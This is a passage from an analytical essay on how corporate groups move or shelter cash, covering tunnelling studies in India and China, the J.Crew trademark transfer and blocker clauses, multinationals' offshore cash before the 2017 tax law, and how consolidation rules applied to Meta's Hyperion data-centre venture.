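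The last row of the table is the weakest, because the difference is not statistically significant and disappears when the top third of firms is compared with the rest. It also matters most, since money flowing towards the family's largest stakes distinguishes tunnelling from other kinds of sharing. Bertrand and colleagues checked whether group firms were just insuring one another. One would expect firms that acted as insurers to hold more cash, but firms where the family owned more did not, and controlling for loans within the group did not change the results.

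The database also did not record which company owned which. If a family owns 10 percent of firms A and B, and B owns 40 percent of A, the family's real stake in A is 14 percent. Without data on these ownership chains, the study used directors' shareholdings as a stand-in. Random errors of this kind would make tunnelling harder to detect.

They then split profit into operating profit, which they defined as sales minus raw materials, energy and wages, and the remainder, which includes bad debts, interest income and one-off items. Operating profit responded to a boom at least as strongly in group firms as in independent ones, and the whole shortfall was in the remainder. They concluded that Indian groups were not mainly using prices on everyday trade to move profit. Some signs were also visible in individual accounts, such as those of Kalyani Steels, which had put over two-thirds of its net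 worth into sister companies that paid it a return of less than 1 percent in 1996–97.

### The challenge to the Indian result

Siegel and Choudhury (2012), in *A Reexamination of Tunneling and Business Groups*, reexamined the same database and reached the opposite conclusion. They objected that in the 1990s the database dropped the history of companies that later failed. Once the provider restored these companies and widened its coverage, the database contained more than 47,000 observations for the same years. Many companies had also disclosed their directors' shareholdings only when they chose to. In addition, the original study treated several years of results from one firm as independent, which makes estimates look more precise than they are. With standard errors that correct for this, the gap between group and independent firms was no longer statistically significant.

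They also offered an innocent explanation for any remaining gap. Independent firms in India were more likely to resell finished goods, while group firms did more manufacturing and paid about two-thirds more excise tax relative to sales. In a boom, a manufacturer has to spend more on electricity, repairs and advertising to increase its sales, while a reseller does not, so the manufacturer keeps less of the extra revenue. In one version of their model with many more controls, a group effect reappeared, but it vanished when they added energy costs back to profit.

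This explanation fits some of the 2002 findings better than others. Bertrand and colleagues subtracted only materials, energy and wages from sales to get operating profit, so spending on repairs and advertising would fall into the remainder, which they called non-operating profit. That remainder was heavily negative even for independent firms, so it must include many ordinary costs, and a fall in it during a boom is poor evidence of tunnelling. The explanation fits energy spending less well, because energy was already deducted in calculating operating profit, where group firms showed no shortfall.

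Siegel and Choudhury's example, a pair of coal companies in West Bengal, also supports their argument less than it seems to. In 2004 the independent company's earnings were 47 percent of sales and the group company's were 4 percent. They attribute the gap to the group company's more complicated products and greater fuel needs, but its fuel bill was only 7 percent of sales, which leaves most of the gap unexplained.

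The statistical criticisms are the stronger ones. They show that this method cannot establish that Indian families took money from their firms, though the families may still have done so. The Chinese evidence is firmer because the loans were on the balance sheets, so researchers did not have to infer them from missing profit.

### Propping up weak affiliates

Controlling shareholders also send money into firms in trouble, a practice economists call propping. *Related Lending*, which covers Chinese listed firms from 2001 to 2005, found loans in both directions, but those taking money out of the firms were larger and more frequent.

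Chinese firms have had to disclose dealings with related parties since 1997, and in the typical year these came to 10 percent of a listed firm's assets. Fisman and Wang followed each company from 1998 to 2008, separating loans, mostly guarantees by the listed firm, from other dealings, such as sales of goods. When a firm's loan dealings rose by 10 percent of its assets, its return on assets was about 0.3 percentage points lower. When its other dealings rose by the same amount, its return was about 0.4 points higher.

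Their explanation is an exchange of favours. The listed firm guarantees the group's borrowing, and when that firm is struggling, the controller overpays for its goods, for instance to keep it from reporting losses that could get it delisted. They say they have not shown causation. A good year might raise both profits and trade with affiliates without any exchange of favours.

Overpaying an affiliate shrinks the base to which a payout rule applies, whether the family wanted to take the money for itself or save the affiliate. The motive matters more to a court deciding whether to order repayment.

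Separating tunnelling from propping would take records of individual deals, showing who paid whom, on what terms, what an outsider would have charged and whether the money was returned. It would also take the family's real stake in both companies, including stakes held through other companies. Tunnelled money should go to firms where the family owns more, whether or not they need it. Propping money should go to firms in trouble, even where the family owns less, and should return when they recover. The records would have to cover many years and include companies that later failed. A controller may rescue a listed firm so that it can keep borrowing through it, and a study that ended with the rescue would make the rescue look generous.

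## Subsidiaries that are reported but lie outside the payout rule

As the Chinese loans showed, money can appear in the accounts and still be out of shareholders' reach. This can also happen legally, if nothing requires a consolidated subsidiary to pay its cash up to the parent.

Two American cases show how this works. The clothing retailer J.Crew was short of cash when it moved a valuable asset out of its lenders' reach, so it had no surplus to shelter. The cash that American multinationals kept in foreign subsidiaries until 2017 was probably mostly surplus, and nobody hid it.

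### Restricted and unrestricted subsidiaries

Lenders to a large company usually limit how much it may borrow, invest elsewhere or pay to its owners, because these can reduce the money available to repay the loan. The limits apply to the company and its "restricted" subsidiaries, but not to its unrestricted ones. According to an article in Law360, an unrestricted subsidiary can freely borrow, pledge its assets and make payments, and it does not guarantee the parent's debt. In return, the company cannot count the subsidiary's income in the earnings figure that its lenders monitor.

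The company's own board decides which subsidiaries are unrestricted, subject to conditions. Typically, the contract must allow the company to invest an amount equal to the subsidiary's full value. Contracts set separate allowances, which lawyers call baskets, for different kinds of investment. The board also usually decides the value of the asset it is moving.

In December 2015 a restricted subsidiary of the indebted media company iHeartCommunications gave shares in Clear Channel Outdoor, a company in the same group, to an unrestricted subsidiary called Broader Media. Dividends on those shares then went to Broader Media, which could spend them as it wished. In July 2016 Broader Media bought about $383 million of iHeart's debt for $222 million. Bondholders objected that iHeart had undervalued the shares to keep the transfer under a $600 million limit, but a court temporarily barred them from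 sending more default notices.

### How J.Crew moved its brand

The private equity firms TPG and Leonard Green took J.Crew private in 2011, largely with borrowed money. By October 2016 J.Crew owed $1.53 billion on a term loan, for which it had pledged nearly all its assets, including its brand. J.Crew's *Form 10-Q* (2016), a quarterly report to the SEC, describes the loan's payout rule. Besides small fixed repayments, J.Crew had to repay lenders according to a yearly calculation of "excess cash flow", the contract's version of surplus. J.Crew had little surplus for the rule to apply to in 2016. Over nine months its operations brought in $19 million, and it spent $59 million on new equipment and other investment.

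A holding company above J.Crew had also issued notes that would fall due in 2019, two years before the term loan. These were payment-in-kind notes, which let the issuer add interest to the debt instead of paying it in cash. They already stood at more than $540 million, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *J. Crew & The Original Trap Door*, and would have grown by another $125 million by 2019. J.Crew wanted to offer the noteholders something better in exchange but had nothing left to pledge. In December 2016 it freed up most of its brand in two steps:

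1. J.Crew transferred 72.04 percent of its trademark rights to J.Crew Cayman, a restricted subsidiary that had not guaranteed the loan. One clause allowed $150 million of investments in subsidiaries of this kind, and a general allowance covered another $100 million. J.Crew valued the rights at $250 million, exactly the sum of the two.
2. J.Crew Cayman passed the rights on to an unrestricted subsidiary. A third clause let a subsidiary like J.Crew Cayman invest any amount in unrestricted subsidiaries, provided that it financed the investment with what it had itself received as an investment.

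Lawyers call this combination the "trap door". The contract capped what J.Crew could send directly to an unrestricted subsidiary at about $100 million, but routing assets through the Cayman Islands more than doubled that. Each clause was common in loans of the time. *The J.Crew “trap door” and its implications*, by the Canadian law firm Torys, says that the limits as a whole were "not unusual or particularly borrower-friendly". It also notes that trademarks are not obviously the "proceeds" of a financing, which weakens J.Crew's reading of the contract. No court ever ruled on this question.

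A share as odd as 72.04 percent suggests that J.Crew worked backwards from the limit, much as Enron's managers worked backwards from 3 percent. J.Crew's balance sheet carried the J.Crew trade name at $380 million, and 72.04 percent of that is $274 million, which is over the limit. J.Crew may not have undervalued the rights, though, because the balance-sheet figure may cover trademarks it did not transfer, and the clauses also allowed an extra amount linked to earnings. Some lenders argued that the true value was far above the limit.

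The unrestricted subsidiary then licensed the brand back to J.Crew for a fee. If J.Crew had been making money, even a fairly priced fee would have reduced the excess cash flow it owed lenders each year.

### The lenders' lawsuits

J.Crew expected its lenders to object, so it sued first. On February 1, 2017, it asked a New York court to declare the transfer valid, naming the term lenders' agent as defendant. Lenders responded with counterclaims. In June, J.Crew offered a settlement in which it would repay $150 million of the term loan at full value, raise the interest rate and accept tighter limits if lenders ratified the transfer. Holders of about 88 percent of the loan eventually agreed, including many who had backed the counterclaims. Nearly all the noteholders accepted new notes secured by the brand, along with shares. King & Spalding put the overall reduction in debt at about $340 million.

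Lenders with about 12 percent of the loan, led by the fund manager Eaton Vance, refused and sued. In *Eaton Vance Mgt. v Wilmington Sav. Fund Socy* (2018), the New York Supreme Court trial judge, who had already declined to halt the deal, dismissed most of their claims. The loan contract let a simple majority of lenders approve most changes. Its no-action clause stopped individual lenders from suing over the collateral without the consent of the agent, which followed the majority. The judge reasoned that such clauses would be useless if a mere conflict of interest among lenders could defeat them.

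In *Eaton Vance Mgt. v. Wilmington Sav. Fund Socy., FSB* (2019), the New York Appellate Division let only one of the dissenting lenders' claims proceed. The contract required every lender's consent to a transfer of "all or substantially all" of the collateral, and the dissenters could still try to prove that J.Crew had made such a transfer. By then, the brand had been securing notes held by other creditors for almost two years.

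The law firm Locke Lord cites a Wall Street Journal report from September 2017 that put expected recoveries on the $1.57 billion term loan at 41 cents on the dollar. Term lenders had at least kept their claim on Madewell, J.Crew's fast-growing sister brand, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. J.Crew filed for bankruptcy in May 2020, early in the pandemic, and Green's *J. Crew files for bankruptcy as pandemic crushes struggling sales* (2020) reported that most creditors had agreed to swap $1.65 billion of debt for shares. Lenders holding 71 percent of the term loan and 78 percent of the brand subsidiary's notes supported the plan, according to Neuffer's *Anchorage, GSO, Davidson Kempner Provide $400MM DIP Facility to J. Crew* (2020). The investment firm Anchorage became the majority owner, according to SFNet's *Anchorage Capital Group Becomes Majority Owner of J. Crew Group* (2020).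 The brand transfer was not to blame for the whole loss, since the chain was already in decline and the pandemic closed shops everywhere. But lenders who once had first claim on the brand ended up sharing the company with people whose notes had ranked far behind them.

### Blocker clauses

Lenders reacted by writing "J.Crew blockers" into new contracts, clauses that forbid moving certain assets to unrestricted subsidiaries. These have become much more common, though the figures vary by market:

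- **US syndicated loans.** These are loans that banks arrange and sell to many investors. 9fin's *US Covenant Trends Report H1 26* (2026) calls blockers "near-standard" in new ones. Older contracts lag behind. Miller (2026), in *Lens on Loopholes Q1’26 Update*, found that 31 percent of the loans in a leading index still let borrowers move intellectual property to unrestricted subsidiaries, within caps, at the end of March.
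- **US high-yield bonds.** Among companies without a private equity owner, 27 percent of new bonds had a blocker in the first half of 2026, up from 14 percent in 2025, according to 9fin.
- **US private credit.** In this market, funds lend to companies directly. Blockers appeared in 45 percent of deals in the third quarter of 2025, up from 15 percent at the start of 2023, according to data from the contract-analysis firm Noetica that Fortune (2025) reported.
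- **Europe.** Every buyout loan and full refinancing that the research firm Octus reviewed in the first half of 2026 had one, according to Conway (2026), in *H1’26 European Leveraged Loans Wrap*. In the same period, contracts gave borrowers more room for transfers to unrestricted subsidiaries in general.

Many blockers stop J.Crew's exact manoeuvre and little else. Aaron Spence, a legal analyst at Octus, graded the blockers in European contracts from 2025 and found at least one serious defect in about 71 percent of those in high-yield bonds and 44 percent of those in loans. The common defects were:

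| Gap in the blocker | Bonds with a blocker | Loans with a blocker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The board can relabel a subsidiary that already owns the asset as unrestricted | 39% | 16% |
| It applies only if the transfer has a "material adverse effect" | 37% | 21% |
| It leaves some of the investment allowances usable | 7% | 13% |
| It covers transfers by the borrower and guarantors but not by other subsidiaries | 4% | 7% |

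Envision Healthcare, an American medical company, used the first gap to get around its lenders' protection. It designated a subsidiary as unrestricted instead of transferring assets to one. Even a well-drafted blocker usually protects only intellectual property, which suits a fashion chain but not a telecoms group. Spence doubts that such a clause would have stopped Altice, whose French and international arms both moved whole businesses beyond their creditors' reach.

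Carelessness explains some of this. Spence describes a 2025 loan whose investors pushed for a blocker and got one, but its flaws would still have allowed the manoeuvre. Bargaining power probably matters too. In Miller's figures, 87 percent of the loans to companies owned by Blackstone, one of the largest private equity firms, still allowed transfers of intellectual property, compared with 28 percent for private equity as a whole and none for Veritas Capital.

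The law firm Orrick's *A “Trap Door” Intact* (2020) recommended protecting all material assets, requiring an outside valuation, capping the share of the group's assets that unrestricted subsidiaries may hold, or abolishing the category. Most lenders have instead closed one route at a time. CreditSights (2026), a credit research firm, was already checking new loan contracts for "Xerox blockers", which are meant to prevent a newer manoeuvre that used a joint venture.

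Courts may offer lenders some help. In January 2026 a New York judge refused to dismiss a suit by minority lenders to STG Logistics over a similar transfer, as Mayer Brown's *New York Court Draws Limits to Encroachment on Sacred Rights in STG Logistics* (2026) reports. The lenders still have to win the case, and J.Crew's dissenting lenders also survived a motion to dismiss.

### Cash that stayed abroad

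A tax, not a contract, kept multinationals' cash out of shareholders' hands. Until 2017 the United States taxed the profits of American companies' foreign subsidiaries, but in most cases only when the subsidiary paid them to its parent. The parent then owed the difference between the American tax and the tax the subsidiary had already paid abroad, as *The Effect of the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017* explains.

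Suppose an American company's Irish subsidiary earned 100 and paid Irish tax at 12.5 percent. Bringing the money home would have cost another 22.5 in American tax, the gap between 12.5 and the American rate of 35. If the profit was in Bermuda, which had no corporate tax, the American tax would have been the full 35. A company that left the money where it was could put off paying indefinitely, and might hope that Congress would lower the rate. If it declared that it had permanently reinvested the earnings abroad, it could also report a higher profit, because it did not have to record the future American tax as an expense.

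According to *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova, 2019), the companies held about $1 trillion in cash abroad by the end of 2017. Fifteen firms had roughly 80 percent of it. The tax research group ITEP puts the Fortune 500's total at $2.6 trillion, but that counts all untaxed foreign earnings, including what companies had spent on factories and other operations. Most of the cash was abroad only in a legal sense, because the subsidiaries had invested it in American bonds.

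Some foreign cash was an ordinary reserve for foreign business, but such reserves cannot explain most of the growth. Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen (2019), in *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash*, used confidential government surveys to measure the cash each subsidiary held. Between 1998 and 2008 the multinationals' foreign cash grew 5.4-fold, while their domestic cash nearly doubled. Falling foreign tax rates explained about 79 percent of the rise in foreign cash relative to assets. In 2008 subsidiaries in Bermuda made 1 percent of foreign sales but held 10 percent of foreign cash.

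Much of this money got there through deals within the group. About 92 percent of the growth occurred in firms that did research and had large sales between their own subsidiaries. A company with valuable patents can register them in a low-tax country and have its other subsidiaries pay to use them. J.Crew's brand licence worked the same way, but its purpose was to escape lenders rather than tax.

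Consolidated accounts included this cash in the group's total, but many companies did not disclose how much was abroad. Researchers without access to the government surveys had to collect the figures by hand from the companies that disclosed them.

### What the money was spent on

Harford, Wang and Zhang (2017), in *Foreign Cash*, found that shareholders valued a company's cash less when more of it was overseas. According to Harford and Wang's summary for Harvard's corporate governance forum, an extra dollar of cash was worth 31 cents less to shareholders when the foreign share of the company's cash was 29 percentage points higher. Tax accounts for only part of that, because even at the full 35 percent rate, the tax on the additional 29 cents held overseas is about 10 cents.

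The rest seems to reflect how companies used the money. Those with more of their cash abroad were more likely to invest too little at home, but only if they could not borrow cheaply instead. When companies with a lot of foreign cash announced acquisitions or capital spending abroad, their share prices did worse than those of other companies making similar announcements. Harford and Wang suggest that directors and shareholders supervise distant subsidiaries less closely.

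Edwards, Kravet and Wilson (2012), in *Permanently Reinvested Earnings and the Profitability of Foreign Cash Acquisitions*, reached a similar conclusion about takeovers. Companies with large amounts of both cash and untaxed foreign earnings made worse foreign purchases when they paid in cash. The published version, *Trapped Cash and the Profitability of Foreign Acquisitions*, found that the buyers' shares and return on assets also did worse afterwards, so the evidence goes beyond investors' initial reaction. Their example is Microsoft's $8.5 billion purchase of Skype, which had its headquarters in Luxembourg. Press commentary suggested that Microsoft bought it partly because it could pay with money it did not want to bring home. Microsoft may have wanted Skype anyway, so the average results are better evidence than this one purchase.

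A tax holiday in the mid-2000s helps test whether the tax causes this pattern or whether companies with a lot of cash abroad are just worse run. For one year, companies could bring foreign earnings home at a tax rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35. The discount on foreign cash shrank during the holiday and returned afterwards. Poor management would not explain this, since badly run companies would not have improved for only one year. Edwards and colleagues found that the holiday also weakened the link between foreign cash and bad acquisitions.

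These results fit Jensen's account of the oil industry quite well. The important difference is that managers had a respectable reason to keep this cash, since paying it out would have cost shareholders a significant amount in tax. But managers who would have kept the cash anyway could give the same reason.

### Taxing the owner without waiting for a dividend

A government can prevent this kind of waiting by taxing the parent on the subsidiary's income as soon as the subsidiary earns it. The United States has done so for some income since the 1960s, under Subpart F of its tax code. Subpart F mainly covers passive income, such as interest, that a company could easily book anywhere. Ordinary business profits largely fell outside it and built up into the $1 trillion.

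The 2017 Tax Cuts and Jobs Act taxed profits that subsidiaries already held abroad as though they had sent the money home, which Project Finance NewsWire's *Repatriated profits go to share buybacks* (2018) calls a "deemed repatriation". Companies owed 15.5 percent on cash and other liquid assets and 8 percent on the rest, payable over eight years, whether or not they brought the money home. For later profits, the law ended the tax on bringing them home and added a minimum tax on foreign income that applies even if the subsidiary keeps the money.

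Smolyansky and colleagues report that companies responded quickly to the change, bringing home $777 billion in 2018, about 78 percent of the cash that had been abroad. The 15 largest holders raised their share buybacks from $86 billion to $231 billion, left dividends almost unchanged and cut their debt by $84 billion. Their investment rose from 2.3 to 2.8 percent of assets, but it had already been rising for several years.

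Most of the cash that the 15 companies had held abroad seems to have still been in the companies at the end of 2018, now in the parent instead of a subsidiary. They had held about $800 billion abroad, and their total cash and securities, at home and abroad, fell by about $225 billion that year. The fall roughly matched their buybacks, although money is fungible and they also had other income and expenses. JPMorgan calculated that the same group had used 95 percent of what it "actually repatriated" for buybacks and debt repayment. The bank expected only 20 to 25 percent of the offshore cash to return in the near term, so it was presumably counting money the companies spent and not money they merely moved.

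The tax change removed a real cost and an excuse, but managers then decided how much to pay shareholders, since no law or contract required these companies to buy back shares.

### Counting the money and passing it up

J.Crew's loan contract required it to pay its lenders, but also let it move assets to entities the contract did not cover. Multinationals' shareholders had financial statements that covered every subsidiary, but no right to any of the cash. A payout rule therefore needs to cover every entity, so that moving money between them does not change what the firm owes, and to require the parent to make its subsidiaries pay it enough to meet that obligation.

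The tax authorities could manage with the first part alone because a large parent can pay a 15.5 percent tax, spread over eight years, from other funds, but an 80 percent payout is too large to pay that way.

The duty to pass money up is hard to draft because an exception that sounds reasonable can exempt too much cash. Some exceptions are justified, for instance where a subsidiary has to keep cash for its own creditors or has outside shareholders who would take part of any dividend. But an exception for cash that would be expensive to bring home would have exempted much of the $1 trillion in 2017. Most of that money was abroad because companies had arranged to earn it where tax was low. Owners would do better to let the subsidiary keep the cash and require the parent to pay the full amount anyway, borrowing if necessary. The multinationals that could borrow cheaply had no trouble paying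 for their investments at home this way.

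## How accounting rules decide which entities are consolidated

A payout rule that covers every entity in a group needs a list of those entities, and the obvious choice is the list used for the group's consolidated accounts. Accountants draw up that list under rules that developed mostly in response to scandals over hidden debts and losses, so the rules are poorly suited to vehicles that hold surplus.

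A company consolidates most entities in which it holds a majority of the votes. This rule often fails for SPEs because their founding documents fix what they do, leaving little or nothing to vote on, and the equity may be a very small stake held by a friendly investor. American accountants used to handle such cases with the 3 percent test, which Enron's managers met by relabelling a loan as equity. In 2003 the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes American accounting rules, replaced that test with an interpretation known as FIN 46, and revised it the same year as FIN 46R. FASB rewrote the central part in 2009. The current rules are in Topic 810 of its codification (ASC 810).

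### Which entities need a special test

A variable interest entity (VIE) is one whose control cannot be judged by votes alone. FASB's *Accounting Standards Update No. 2009-17* (2009) gives three conditions, any one of which is enough:

1. The entity has too little equity at risk to finance itself, so someone else has to agree to absorb losses, for instance by guaranteeing its loans.
2. The equity investors as a group lack something owners normally have, such as the power to direct the entity, the obligation to bear its losses or the right to its profits.
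3. Some investors have votes out of proportion to their share of gains and losses, and the entity works almost entirely for an investor with too few votes.

The old test allowed a firm to guarantee all of an SPE's debt. Now a guarantee is evidence that the SPE has too little equity, because the bank would presumably not have lent without the guarantee. The rules also presume that equity below 10 percent of assets is too little unless the firm can show otherwise, but equity above 10 percent is not automatically enough.

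FASB also restricted what counts as equity at risk. It excludes fees and gifts that the investor received from the entity or anyone else involved with it, and money that the investor borrowed from any of them or with their guarantee. The exclusion of borrowed money would have disqualified nearly all the equity in Enron's Chewco.

These conditions apply to how an entity was set up, so a company that had enough equity at the start does not become a VIE just because it loses money.

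The equity condition does not catch sheltered surplus, because a vehicle with 50 in cash and no debts needs no outside support. It might still be a VIE if its documents limited its nominal owners to, say, 1 a year, because FASB treats such owners as lacking the right to profits. If the owners can take all the profits and vote on how to run the vehicle, it is an ordinary company, and whoever holds most of the votes consolidates it.

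### Power and exposure

A VIE's primary beneficiary must consolidate it. The primary beneficiary is the party that has both the power to direct the activities that matter most to the VIE's economic performance and an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the VIE. It does not have to own shares. According to a 2015 FASB update, it could be a lender or a guarantor.

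Accountants therefore start by working out which activities matter most. For a VIE that owns a pool of loans, the most important one might be deciding what to do when borrowers default. Whoever would make that decision has the power even if no borrower has defaulted yet.

Other people's rights can complicate the answer. The 2009 rules settle the common cases like this:

| Situation | Who has the power |
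| --- | --- |
| One investor can dismiss the manager on its own | Possibly that investor |
| Ten investors could dismiss the manager if they voted together | Still the manager |
| A lender can veto the sale of important assets | Not the lender, whose right is only protective |
| Two unrelated parties must both agree to every key decision | Nobody |
| Unrelated parties direct different activities | Whoever directs the activity that matters most |

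If nobody has the power, nobody consolidates. Two firms that run a vehicle jointly, for instance, would each use the equity method.

The exposure part of the test has no percentage threshold. FASB does not require a calculation of expected losses and says such a calculation cannot settle the question alone. When a party's exposure far exceeds its stated power, accountants must consider whether it has more power than the documents suggest, but this mismatch is also only an indication.

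### Relatives, agents and managers

A firm could try to avoid consolidation by keeping its exposure to a VIE and giving a friendly party power over it. FASB therefore lists "de facto agents" whose interests may be counted with the firm's own. They include the firm's officers, employees and directors, anyone who received a stake in the VIE as a gift or loan from the firm, and anyone who depends on the firm's financial support. They usually also include any party that cannot sell its stake without the firm's approval.

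Later amendments narrowed the count. A party that runs a VIE now generally counts only its proportionate share of a related party's interest. If it owns 25 percent of a company that owns 40 percent of the VIE, its indirect interest is 10 percent. If it owns none of the related party, it counts none of that interest, as Deloitte's *Decision-Maker or Service-Provider Fees* explains. Under the same guide, a fee for running an entity does not count as an interest in it if the fee is commensurate with the work, the terms are market terms, and the manager has no other interest in the entity, directly or through related parties. A manager that meets these conditions is a hired agent and does not consolidate the entity.

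PwC's *Related parties* describes a case in which one subsidiary of a group runs a partnership for a fee and a sister subsidiary owns 25 percent of it. Neither consolidates the partnership, unless the group split the roles to avoid consolidation. Their common parent would normally still have both power and exposure through them, so the split affects only the subsidiaries' own accounts, which would be enough to defeat a payout rule based on one subsidiary's accounts.

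According to the decision chart in BDO's *Control and Consolidation Under ASC 10*, if a variable interest entity (VIE) does substantially all its business for one related party that has an interest in it, that party may have to consolidate the VIE even though someone else makes the decisions.

These rules do not cover the simplest way to shelter surplus. Suppose a firm pays 80 for consulting worth 30 to a vehicle that its managers personally own. The firm owns no shares in the vehicle, has guaranteed nothing and has no right to its profits. The managers control the vehicle and receive its gains. FASB lets accountants disregard terms that have no real substance, but the managers' ownership is real. The firm's accounts would leave the vehicle out, probably correctly, since the firm does not control it. The firm's owners would have to find the overpayment of 50 through the related-party disclosures.

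Not-for-profit organizations are exempt from the VIE rules unless a business uses one to get around them. Weaver's *Complex VIE Guidance Offers an Escape Clause for Private Companies* describes another exception, available since 2018, that lets private companies skip the VIE analysis and use a simpler method. It covers entities under common control, such as a landlord company owned by the same family as its tenant. Many payout rules would presumably apply to companies like these.

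### Control under IFRS 10

International rules have one test for every kind of entity. Under the IFRS Foundation's *International Financial Reporting Standard 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011), an investor controls an entity if it has all of the following:

- power, which means existing rights that let it direct the activities that significantly affect the entity's returns
- exposure or rights to variable returns, which can be gains, losses or both
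- the ability to use its power to affect its own returns.

The last requirement separates principals from agents. A fund manager who uses power over other people's money mainly for their benefit is an agent. In examples published with the standard, a manager who earns market-rate fees and holds a 2 percent stake in the fund is an agent. If the manager holds a 20 percent stake and investors can dismiss it only for breach of contract, it may well be a principal and have to consolidate the fund.

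Power over an entity is hardest to identify when its founders settled every important decision in advance. The guide *Consolidated Financial Statements (IFRS 10)* notes that power over such entities can come from contracts instead of votes. Accountants look at which decisions remain. One of the standard's examples is an entity that only buys receivables and collects them. Collection is routine, so the decisions that matter are about customers who don't pay, and whoever makes those decisions has power over the entity. Accountants also consider who designed the entity and who has promised to keep it working as designed, but under the American rules, helping with the design does not by itself give a party power.

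Deciding who should consolidate a vehicle that holds surplus on preset terms would be harder than for a pool of receivables. If the vehicle's documents required it to buy government bonds for ten years and then pay the money to a named company, there might be almost no decisions left to make. The party most likely to have power over the vehicle would be whoever could change the documents, if anyone could.

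In 2015 the IFRS Interpretations Committee considered a vehicle that owns one asset and leases it to one tenant. The vehicle has a right to the rent and to whatever the asset is worth when the lease ends. The activities that matter for deciding who controls it are therefore managing the risk that the tenant won't pay, and selling or re-letting the asset after the lease. The right to use the asset would not typically give the tenant power over these activities. The committee added that a tenant could still control the vehicle through other rights, including rights in the lease that go beyond using the asset.

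### What firms must disclose about entities they leave out

Both sets of rules require firms to disclose information in the notes to their accounts about entities they do not consolidate. According to the accounting firm BDO's guide to IFRS 10, the international standard IFRS 12 requires disclosures about structured entities, which are roughly equivalent to VIEs, whether or not the investor consolidates them. The investor must describe the entities' purpose, size and financing, and report the most it could lose from its interests in them. ASC 810 also requires a firm to report its maximum exposure to loss from VIEs that it does not consolidate.

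A firm's maximum exposure to loss does not show how much money a vehicle holds. If a firm owns 2 percent of a vehicle with 50 in cash and has made no commitments to it, its maximum exposure is 1, which leaves out the other 49. An entry for the vehicle's total size would be more useful to an owner looking for retained money.

IAS 24 in the international rules and ASC 850 in the American ones require a firm to disclose its related-party relationships, the amounts of the transactions and the balances outstanding, including for companies that its managers control. An owner would learn from the note that the firm paid 80 for consulting, but not that the work was worth 30.

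### Hyperion

The best-known current test of the American rules is a joint venture between Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital. In October 2025 Meta moved Hyperion, a data centre it was building in Louisiana, into the venture, which holds buildings and supports debt but does not shelter surplus.

Under the terms Meta (2025) announced, the Blue Owl funds own 80 percent and Meta 20 percent. Each side pays its share of about $27 billion in development costs, or about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta. Meta contributed land and unfinished construction, the funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta withdrew about $3 billion. Meta manages the construction and the property and will rent the whole campus when it is finished.

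The leases run for only four years at a time, with options to extend. A lender would not normally finance a building this specialized on a four-year lease, so Meta also gave a residual value guarantee for the first 16 years. If Meta leaves and certain conditions hold, it pays the shortfall between the campus's value then and a preset threshold, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. If the threshold were $24 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would pay $9 billion. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee was decisive in setting off a bidding war among lenders.

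The borrower, a holding company called Beignet Investor, owns part of Blue Owl's stake. It sold a record $27.3 billion of bonds, according to Wallstreetcn's *$27 billion data center project not consolidated* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, Meta (2026) accepts that the joint venture is a VIE. One likely reason is that the guarantee protects the owners from losses that equity investors would normally bear. Meta puts its maximum exposure to loss at $45.99 billion:

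| Part of Meta's exposure | $ billion |
| --- | --- |
| Book value of its 20 percent stake | 2.37 |
| Rent for the first lease terms | 12.31 |
| Guarantee, at its highest | about 28 |
| Money it still expects to put in (the remainder) | about 3.3 |

That is more than the campus will cost to build, so Meta clearly meets the exposure part of the test, and whether it consolidates depends entirely on the power part.

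Meta says the decisions that most affect the venture's performance are those about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It says it is not the primary beneficiary because it does not have the power to direct these activities. Meta adds that this conclusion required significant judgement, including about future conditions that might affect the campus's value and the payments under the guarantee.

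Critics doubt this. According to Wallstreetcn, they argue that Meta knows how to run AI data centres and Blue Owl is a financial firm, so the venture's success depends on Meta's decisions and expertise. Meta also decides whether remarketing happens. The leases begin in 2029 and Meta can extend them for up to 20 years in total, so Blue Owl's side might not have to look for another tenant until 2049. If it has to look earlier, Meta will already bear much of any fall in value under the guarantee. In January 2026 four Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren, asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of American financial regulators, to investigate the risks of AI-related debt, and named the Meta venture as typical of the arrangements that worried them.

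Meta has a respectable reply under the accounting rules. Power that depends on a future event still counts as power, so it doesn't matter that the remarketing may be decades away. Meta builds and manages the campus as a contractor, and its option to renew is a tenant's right. The international committee's 2015 reasoning also treats re-letting a leased asset as one of the activities that matter. The guarantee is relevant to exposure, but large exposure alone does not make a party the primary beneficiary.

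Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young, accepted the treatment but listed it as a critical audit matter, the label for the most difficult judgements in an audit. It called the conclusion "particularly challenging" to audit. Wallstreetcn reports that auditors rarely apply this label to a single prominent deal at a large client.

The reply makes the treatment defensible, but Meta's case is weaker than an ordinary tenant's because an ordinary tenant does not guarantee the building's value. FASB's instruction to consider whether large exposure indicates unstated power seems meant for cases like this, and reasonable accountants could disagree about the treatment.

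Consolidating the venture alone would not add the $27.3 billion of bonds to Meta's balance sheet, because they are the debt of Beignet Investor, one of the venture's investors. Meta's balance sheet would gain the campus, and Blue Owl's 80 percent would appear as outside owners' equity. Meta would add the bonds only if it also had to consolidate Beignet, which would need a separate analysis. They would increase Meta's long-term debt of $58.75 billion by nearly half.

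Under a payout rule, the vehicle would at first increase payouts rather than shelter surplus. If Meta owed its shareholders 80 percent of its cash after investment, building Hyperion on its own would reduce that cash by $27 billion. Building it through the venture would reduce it by only $5.4 billion, so shareholders would receive about $17 billion more during construction and less in later years as Meta paid rent, which would benefit those who sold before payouts fell.

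### Shadow borrowing

Hyperion is one of many such deals. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), a short analysis by staff of the Bank for International Settlements, describes the usual pattern. A joint venture or SPE buys or builds a data centre with equity from several sponsors and privately placed debt. The technology company takes a minority stake, signs long-term leases or agrees to buy computing capacity, and may add guarantees. The company thus replaces a large upfront payment with operating expenses over many years. The analysis calls this "shadow borrowing", because the obligations are economically similar to debt but stay mostly off corporate balance sheets.

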